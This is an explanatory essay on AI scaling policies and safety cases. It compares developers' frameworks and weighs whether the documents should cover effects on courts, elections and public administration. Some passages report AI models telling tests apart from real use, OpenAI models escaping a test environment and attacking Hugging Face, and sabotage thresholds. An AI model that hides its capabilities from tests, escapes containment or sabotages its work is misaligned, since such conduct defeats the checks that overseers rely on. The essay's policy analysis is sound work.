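# Should AI Safety Cases and Scaling Policies Require Studies of Societal and Institutional Effects?

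## What safety cases and scaling policies are, and what they cover today

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Two kinds of document set out how they decide. A *scaling policy* is a developer's published rules for which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Developers have published scaling policies since 2023. Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power, and AI developers have only begun to write them.

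Safety cases and scaling policies deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. They seldom cover a model's effects on elections, courts, the press, public administration or public debate, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether they should. Some would require a study of these effects before a model is released, while others would keep the documents narrow. People in the middle agree that the studies are needed but would conduct them under a procedure separate from the company's safety documents.

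### Claim, argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a stated context. The argument is open to challenge. It starts with a claim, gives reasons for believing it, and attaches evidence to each reason.

For example, the operator of a nuclear power station might have to show that the reactor will stay cool if the station loses its connection to the grid. The claim is that this loss will not damage the reactor fuel. The argument is that any one of several diesel generators can power the cooling pumps, and that the generators are far enough apart that no single fire or flood could stop them all. The evidence consists of start-up tests, failure records, a flood survey and a calculation of how much heat the reactor fuel gives off after shutdown. Because the reasoning is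 written down, a sceptical reader can check it for weaknesses. If all the generators share one diesel tank, the argument no longer supports the claim, even if every test record is accurate.

For an AI model, the claim might be that offering the model through a website will not make it significantly more likely that someone with undergraduate training in biology builds a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual arguments for such claims into inability, control and alignment. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and the evidence might be trials in which novices with the model get no further than novices without it. A control argument is that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, will prevent harm even if the model has the skill, and the evidence comes from testers who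 tried to get past them. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful act, which suits harms that the model itself might start.

Inability arguments also share an assumption, that tests reveal what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore have a skill even if it does poorly when tested for it.

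A safety case depends on the setting in which a system is deployed as much as on the system itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment to include both access through a company's own service and the open release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A control argument that relies on the company's filters can hold for the company's service, but it fails once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

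A safety case can address any kind of harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which does not itself specify which harms count. A developer could write a case for the claim that a model will not worsen the information voters get before an election, though finding the evidence would be much harder than testing generators. In practice, the scaling policy determines which claims a developer has to defend.

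### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), for example, starts with threat models, which are specific accounts of how a model could contribute to harm. In one of them, a person or small group with basic technical training uses a model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic uses this threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with that training carry out such an attack.

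The developer then has to determine whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. A low score helps rule the ability out, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI also consults human experts and commissions more expensive outside evaluations. It treats each result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because better tools or techniques may later improve the same model's performance. It has also treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

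Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply safeguards. For the weapons threshold above, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Bengio and colleagues call such rules if-then commitments.

Companies have different policies for what happens when safeguards are not ready, and these policies have changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Its 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, reasoning that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers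 could set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. OpenAI's main scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is firmer. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI halts further development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet the standard for that level.

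A *release condition* is a finding that a company must make before it may release a model. Much of Anthropic's current policy instead requires the company to carry out and publish analyses. Adding societal studies to a policy of this kind would lead to more published analysis but would not necessarily delay a release.

The last step is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In the Risk Report, the company must explain whether and why it believes a model's benefits justify the risks it has identified.

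### How they fit together, and who approves them

A scaling policy applies to a whole company and outlasts any one model. It sets the claims to be argued in a safety case, which covers a single system. Bengio and colleagues found that once safeguards are in place, developers' policies commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk. Policies and safety cases have lately moved closer together. Anthropic has built its recommendations for the industry around strong arguments for safety, in place of its older numbered safety levels. At one threshold, for example, a developer should argue strongly that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, which is in substance a safety case.

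OpenAI wants such arguments made earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), it listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. These cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. They concern what a model may do inside the laboratory, which bears less directly on elections and courts than release decisions do.

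AI developers mostly approve their own safety cases, whereas a nuclear operator submits its case to a regulator that can refuse permission. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if the decision relies heavily on *marginal* risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists several internal councils with the same function at Google DeepMind.

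Outsiders have a growing but limited role in these policies. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply their policies to the EU AI Office. A Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own policy. GovAI traces the Californian, New York and European rules partly to developers' voluntary policies, so a subject that developers leave out may also be missing from legislation. Anthropic also commits to outside review of its Risk Reports in some cases, mainly when a report covers a very capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have significant expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities. A specialist in electoral administration or court procedure would not meet that criterion, even if they were well placed to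 judge a model's effects on elections or courts.

### Effects on institutions, and the other "societal risk"

*Societal and institutional effects* are changes in how institutions and public debate work, as distinct from injury to identifiable people. Suppose millions of people consult a chatbot before an election. If it gives one voter the wrong registration deadline, that voter may be unable to vote and can complain. If it gives the same wrong date to everyone in a region who asks, or describes one party's programme slightly more fully than another's, it changes the information on which the electorate as a whole votes. Probably nobody could then identify a particular person whose vote the chatbot changed.

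Courts face a different strain. A litigant without a lawyer can use a model to write a competent complaint in minutes. This may well improve access to justice, but it also lets filings grow faster than the number of judges. If some of those filings cite decisions that do not exist, clerks have to check every citation, including those of careful lawyers. Besides harming the opponent in each case, a steady flow of false citations lengthens waiting times and reduces how much judges can trust anything the parties submit.

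Officials who decide welfare claims might ask a model for advice on each one. The advice may be better, on average, than their unaided judgment. But if every office uses the same model, one mistake repeats across the whole system, and after some years few staff may have enough practice deciding claims themselves to notice it. Appeals also lose some of their value if the official hearing them consults the same model.

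Nobody in these examples intends harm, and the model may be working roughly as its developers wanted. Most institutional effects differ in this way from *harmful manipulation*, the EU code of practice's term for the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The term "societal risk" can also cause confusion, because safety engineers already use it for accidents that kill many people at once, as opposed to the risk that any one individual runs. Suppose that one industry kills one worker every year, while another has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an accident that kills a hundred people. Both average one death a year, but engineers distinguish them by plotting the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, and the hundred-death accident stands out as the societal risk. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is similar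 in that it includes contributions to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model could change how courts work without causing any deaths, so a developer can truthfully say that it assesses "societal risk" without having studied effects on institutions.

### What the current documents cover

The table below lists the risk domains in the main documents. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the editions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

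| Document | Edition | Risk domains | Closest entry to institutions or public debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Disruption of the global balance of power, as a reason for the research threshold |
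| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | Misuse (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation); machine-learning research; misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
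| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | As compared in February 2026 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | None |
| World Internet Conference committee, Frontier AI Safety and Governance | November 2026 | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structural risks; catastrophic and existential risks | Information integrity; social cognition and structural risks |

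The last row takes its categories from a committee report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), rather than from a company's framework. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve developers' frameworks, but none is from a Chinese company, although seventeen Chinese companies made joint safety pledges in December 2024 and updated them in 2025. The report has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent but does not commit those companies to anything. Its list is by far the broadest in the table, yet Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not recommend assessing slow social effects before release. They recommend capability tests and thresholds before deployment for dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over time.

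OpenAI has two rows because it keeps two documents. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an application of it to new laws. Only the Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation. OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion as a risk category in February 2025, but the company removed it from the Preparedness Framework that April.

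OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that day. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company had also concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tied these events to stronger monitoring, alignment and containment during training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of that training. These accounts suggest that the revision will focus on cyber capability and containment, and there is no sign yet that it will cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated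 September 1, still applied the existing framework, and the company appears to have published no successor by December 2026.

Manipulation is the only entry in the developers' rows that clearly concerns public debate. Google DeepMind, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 list it in their frameworks, three of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues compare. The category would cover a political group that used a model to run a covert campaign before an election, but not a chatbot that gives a region the wrong voter registration date, overloaded courts, or officials who rely too heavily on AI advice.

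Of the developers' documents in the table, OpenAI's comes closest to naming the erosion of democratic values as a risk, with its wording about undermining democratic processes. But this wording has little effect on the release decision, because OpenAI has defined three tiers of severity for each of the other domains in that document and none for manipulation. Without a tier, there is no threshold that could trigger an if-then commitment. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than evaluation before it.

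In its scaling policy, Anthropic gives threats to international security and rapid shifts in the global balance of power as reasons for monitoring automated research. It also expects its threshold for misaligned systems to apply one day to AI used inside governments. That threshold concerns whether a system might commit sabotage, so an honest system on which officials had come to depend too much would pass. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only important ones, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. However, the scaling policy attaches no threshold to what that research finds. The Risk Reports also weigh risks against benefits somewhat unevenly. On a plain reading of the policy, social benefits of any size can count in favour of releasing a model, but only catastrophic risks count against it.

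Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks tend to concentrate on a subset of risk domains, mostly CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover subjects such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. They give unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent as examples of prominent risks that receive less emphasis. Because these grave harms fall on identifiable people, the finding shows that the frameworks are narrow but not that institutional effects are their most important omission. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and its 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the previous edition covered, but keeps chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. According to the report, setting an acceptable level is hard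 for any risk and hardest for risks with wide societal impacts, which helps to explain the developers' caution.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria concern the management of catastrophic risk, so readers can infer little about societal effects from these totals. The grading also predates Anthropic's third-generation policy and OpenAI's legal framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

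Most companies scored near zero on the part of the grading that covers commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks use predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and define no process for detecting threats outside them. If a model were slowly changing how a court system or a welfare office worked, most of these frameworks would not make anyone at the company responsible for noticing.

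## The case for requiring societal studies before release

Supporters of mandatory societal studies want to make developers responsible for noticing slow changes in institutions, and to require them to do this work before releasing a model. Legislators and press-freedom groups made related demands while the EU was drafting its code of practice.

A strict requirement would allow a model's release only if someone with authority found its likely effects on institutions acceptable. A milder version would require only studying those effects and publishing the results. Most of the researchers whose work supports a requirement have not themselves called for the strict version, so it matters which version each of their arguments supports.

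### Safety depends on the setting

If a safety case depends on the setting as well as the model, it is incomplete until it covers the places where people will use the model. For a public chatbot, those places include courts, newsrooms and government offices.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They distinguish upstream safety, which concerns what a model can do wherever people use it, from downstream safety, which concerns what happens when a system built on the model does a particular job in a particular place. They observe that work on safety cases for the most capable models has been almost entirely upstream.

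One of their examples comes from intensive care. Hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion, but in an emergency the doctor may tell the nurse to start, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. Software that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Testing the software on its own would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how the ward works in practice.

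BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives. An integrated argument connects social and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded argument follows established safety engineering practices, such as starting from hazards and matching the effort to the risk. At the top level of the safety case, the developer argues that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears risk without benefit. The next level down is an argument about the whole system, including the people who operate it, and the level below that is an argument about the model.

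The York researchers illustrate the tracing with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors know that suddenly changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made one in 3 per cent. Retraining the model with a penalty for abrupt changes reduced its figure to 8 per cent. The researchers could write that penalty only because they knew that abrupt changes can harm patients.

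In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues similarly proposed broader testing, with layers for capability, human interaction and systemic impact. If a chatbot gives voters a wrong registration deadline, a capability test would measure how often the date is wrong. A study of human interaction would examine whether voters believe the chatbot or check with the electoral office. A study of systemic impact would measure whether registration falls across the region or people trust the result less. The capability score alone is a poor measure of harm, because the harm also depends on how many voters check the date. Even a rare error matters a great deal if nobody checks.

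Supporters can add that developers already reason about society when they assess weapons risks. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone also wants to use the knowledge and has the resources to do so. Any threat model about a malicious novice therefore contains assumptions about people, laboratories and supplies. A developer that already considers these social factors needs a reason to leave out courts and elections.

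The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know the setting where it will be used. Habli and colleagues recommend assessing safety risk as soon as the context of use is settled, which may be long after the developer has finished its work. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that developers of the underlying models often lack the knowledge needed for such an assessment. On this view, a court that buys an AI system should be the one to study it, because the court knows its own procedures.

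That works for the court's own system but not for the complaints that litigants write at home with a public chatbot. The developer deployed that chatbot and decided who could use it and on what terms, so it is the natural party to study the consequences. The argument from setting is strong for a developer's own consumer products but much weaker for models that other companies build into theirs. This reasoning also extends the BIG argument further than Habli and colleagues do. Their worked examples include hospital treatment, drones, a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, and in these the main danger is injury to particular people.

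### Slow damage may be hard to undo

Scaling policies focus on catastrophes largely because catastrophes are severe and irreversible. If the slow decline of institutions can be as severe and irreversible, the policies should cover it for the same reason.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It offers two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so an economy that ignored its workers and customers would soon stop working. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than voting does, and that it is easy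 to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Governments depend on taxes, most of which come from people's work, so they have reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI systems come to do most of the work, the revenue comes from AI profits and that reason weakens. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and on officials and judges, who can soften a harsh rule when they apply it. Automating these jobs removes those checks on the government one by one, though elections may continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

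This can happen even if no official wants it. A government that keeps people in every post may fall behind rival states that automate, and it will pay more for slower administration. Remedies in one area can also cause damage in another. If a government replaces lost wages with an income for everyone, funded by taxes on AI, citizens are better off, but they come to depend on the government for their living while it no longer depends on them as it once did. Kulveit and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that people would notice and stop the process, arguing that the companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on influencing policy and public opinion.

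The argument is weakest in its claim that such a change would be irreversible. Countries have rebuilt courts, newspapers and free elections after long dictatorships. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those recoveries relied on a dependence on people that AI threatens. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their populations because they needed skilled workers. In their view, this education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A government that did not need skilled workers would have had less reason to educate its people. If they are right, past recoveries are weak evidence that a society in which AI does most of the work could also recover.

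But the same reasoning limits the claim, because damage becomes permanent only when the dependence has largely gone. Until then, a court overwhelmed by machine-written complaints can change its filing rules or hire more clerks. A welfare office whose staff no longer know how to decide claims is in a worse position, since the people who could have trained new staff may have left, but it can still recover in a few years at some expense. Most of the effects that a developer could study today can also be reversed, though doing so would take time and money.

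Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the mechanism itself, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is how a rumour can bring down a solvent bank. Alarm about AI could therefore produce political movements and open conflict well before institutions had decayed, and these could halt or redirect the process. The objection is a good one for the early stages but loses force later, because strikes put little pressure on employers who no longer need the workers. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms he expects to matter, so he is arguing for a wider range of possible futures, without claiming that institutions will recover.

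Even if the danger is real, requiring studies before release may be a poor way to address it. Kulveit and colleagues believe people could lose influence through many small shifts, without any single transformative advance. If so, every model might pass its own study while the total damage grew. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event, and places much of the work of managing it downstream, in how society adopts AI. Supporters can answer that regulators limit each factory's emissions even though no single factory makes a city's air unfit to breathe. The comparison is fair, but regulators can measure emissions in tonnes, and nobody has an equivalent unit for a model's contribution to an institution's decline.

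Kulveit and colleagues' proposals reflect this difficulty. They want to track AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. A statistical office could collect these figures, but a developer could not, least of all for a model that nobody has used yet. Developers could act on two of their other suggestions, which are to test how well models write persuasive prose or influence people's emotions and to monitor how deployed systems affect their users. They also discuss taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but do not propose requiring a study before release.

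Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) describe damage that could come much sooner in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They define an institution as the shared norms and roles that govern a field such as law or medicine, not as any one court or hospital. Institutions last, they say, because people inside and outside them believe in their purpose and competence, and because the people inside learn from one another and adapt. They argue that AI systems weaken institutions in three ways, even when everyone uses the systems as designed. Staff hand over skilled work and lose the skill. Automated decisions remove occasions when someone would have stopped to think or disagreed with a colleague. People who consult a machine spend less time with each other, so they have fewer chances to build a common purpose.

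A judge who has to write out the reasons for a ruling sometimes finds that they do not hold up, and changes the ruling. If a model drafts the reasons, the judge may sign a well-written text without noticing that the reasoning is flawed. The parties would see faster rulings but have no way of knowing that the court had lost this check on its decisions.

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", though they accept that many institutions were fragile and slow before AI arrived. They consider a more hopeful proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI in public administration if a human remains clearly accountable, staff can check whether the system works, and the system does not reduce the administration's legitimacy or its care for the public. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time and money will not keep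 to these conditions for long.

Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion is hard to reconcile with a demand for studies. If AI harms institutions even in the best deployments, there is little left to study, and the logical response is to keep AI out of institutions. Studies are useful only if some uses do damage and others do not. The conditions that Schmitz and Bryson set out would therefore serve supporters of a study requirement better, because an investigator could check whether a given court or agency meets them. Hartzog and Silbey still provide a useful list of things to look for, such as lost skills, missing occasions for disagreement and less contact between colleagues.

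### Usage data and the moment of release

Another argument for requiring these studies is that developers have information that outside researchers mostly lack. A company that runs a chatbot can see how many people ask it about voting, how many use it to draft court papers, and what it tells them. Reuel and colleagues mention that reliable figures on the use of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, are hard to obtain because companies rarely report them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers more generally for disclosing little about their testing and risk management, which leaves the companies and the evaluators they hire to verify the companies' claims. The paper is about catastrophic accidents, but outsiders who want to study AI's effects on courts face the same obstacle.

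Supporters also argue for requiring the studies before release because that is when a developer has a strong reason to cooperate with whoever can delay the launch. After release, businesses and schools build the model into their work. Withdrawing it would then hurt them as well as the developer, so an authority will hesitate to threaten withdrawal. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

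The two points fit together only partly, because there is no usage data before release. The developer knows what testers did with the model but not what the public will do with it. On its own, the argument from data supports only a duty to share information after release. It doesn't support even that for models with public weights, since people run them on their own machines and the developer sees little of what they do. Yet release matters most as a last chance to intervene when the weights are public.

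Developers can study some societal effects before releasing a model. Most have released models before, and records of how people used the last one give a fair idea of how they will use the next. If many people already draft court complaints with the current version, the developer can reasonably ask how a more fluent version will affect the courts. The developer can also release the model to a limited group first and study that group. Some effects can be studied without usage data. For example, researchers can measure how persuasive a model is in experiments with volunteers before anyone else has access to it.

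An authority could also make release depend on arrangements for later study. Before launch, the developer would have to show that it will record certain kinds of use, give qualified researchers access to suitably anonymised figures, and report at set intervals. This would let the authority use its leverage before release to obtain data that exists only afterwards. Because developers release new models often, the authority could also refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had handed over what it promised about the last. Such a rule would delay developers that did not cooperate, but it would not require anyone to find that a model's effects on institutions are acceptable. The arguments from data and timing do not justify that requirement.

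### What developers report when nobody makes them

The remaining argument is that developers will not do much of this work voluntarily. Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each report and source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no mention, to 3, for enough detail that a reader could understand and interpret the evaluation.

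Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers gathered the material. They searched for outside studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, which are likely to be detailed, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The developers' low average is still informative on its own. In a sample of prominent developers, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

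Some reporting has also become worse. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. The decline in environmental reporting especially helps supporters of a requirement, because it shows that companies used to do such reporting, which undermines the excuse that it is impossible.

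The researchers interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten people are too few to represent an industry, but these accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

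The study does not directly measure how much developers neglect societal studies. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people deploy a model. They also scored what companies published, and a company may study more than it publishes. Supporters can reasonably argue that the omission strengthens their case. If developers report so little about topics they can assess in their own laboratories, they are unlikely to report more about how courts function, which is harder to study and does not attract customers.

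A requirement might, however, produce paperwork instead of knowledge. Some interviewees said that good methods do not exist for most of the seven topics, and requiring studies by law would not create them. Reuel and colleagues warn that attention to reporting gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that heavier duties could fall hardest on small developers. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases carry the same risk of superficial compliance. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 pointed out that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety.

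The best reply is that methods tend to improve when there is demand for them. Companies test thoroughly for toxic content because customers worry about their reputations, according to the interviewees, and that steady interest has helped make it one of the easier topics to measure. A legal duty to study effects on institutions could create similar interest, provided somebody competent reads the results and can send poor work back. Reuel and colleagues want governments to require more disclosure from developers, combined with standard templates, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and money and access for independent evaluators. A government could adopt all of these measures without delaying the release of any model.

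## The case for keeping safety cases and scaling policies narrow

People who want narrow safety documents think only a short list of disasters that are grave, testable and hard to undo should be able to stop a release. They can accept that AI may also harm courts, elections or public debate, but they would leave those harms to other laws and bodies. OpenAI has published unusually explicit criteria for such a list.

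### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Tracking means testing major models for the capability and preparing safeguards. The table applies the criteria to mass persuasion and to the decline of institutions. OpenAI has not published such an assessment, so the last two columns are an interpretation of its criteria.

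| Test | What OpenAI requires | Mass persuasion | Institutional decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Passes | Doubtful, because the path is long |
| Measurable | Tests of the model that closely track the potential for severe harm | Passes in part | Fails |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Passes in extreme cases | Possible in money, hard to show in deaths |
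| Net new | An outcome that existing tools (for example, those of 2021) could not achieve at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Probably passes | Passes for some effects |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Disputed | Mostly fails |

Suppose a hostile government uses a model during an epidemic to hold private conversations with millions of people, and talks many of them out of taking a vaccine. Thousands could die, so there is a causal path to severe harm. OpenAI's fourth test takes scale and cost into account, and although propaganda is much older than AI, nobody in 2021 could afford a tailored conversation with every citizen. The harm is harder to measure. Researchers can test how far a model shifts volunteers' opinions, but they can't infer much from a small shift in an experiment about how many people would refuse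 a vaccine. The campaign would also take weeks, which would give health officials some time to answer it.

Institutional decline meets the tests less well. If courts receive more machine-written complaints than they can handle, the model has only written well, as its developer intended. The damage depends on how many people file complaints and how the courts respond, so the developer has no dangerous skill to test for. The damage could still be large. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so if courts and agencies worked badly enough to cut output by 1 per cent, the loss would be about $300 billion a year. But a developer could hardly show before release that its model would cause such a loss. The decline would also be gradual, and the courts could still correct it in its early stages.

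The fifth test provides the best reason for a narrow list. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, nobody can undo the release, so the developer has to make the right decision beforehand. The developer and the courts will have later chances to respond to a model that slowly lengthens court delays, when they know more. Holding back a useful model therefore makes more sense in the pandemic case.

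However, OpenAI does not apply its tests evenly. It tracks AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because a rapid acceleration could have severe consequences that it calls hard to predict. OpenAI can measure how much a model speeds up research, but tracing how faster research could lead to thousands of deaths is no easier than tracing how mass persuasion could.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

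The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. A model would reach the highest level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by 2025. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that this was the highest rating at which OpenAI then allowed a release.

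Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, removed the persuasion category. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the state laws it was supporting in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI content. The company would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant for catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". The company later returned to manipulation in its separate document for European law.

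Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, was fairly neutral about the change when he spoke to Goldman and Kahn. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or address it through its usage rules. He called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". Contested evidence is a poor basis for stopping a release, but it is a reason to continue testing.

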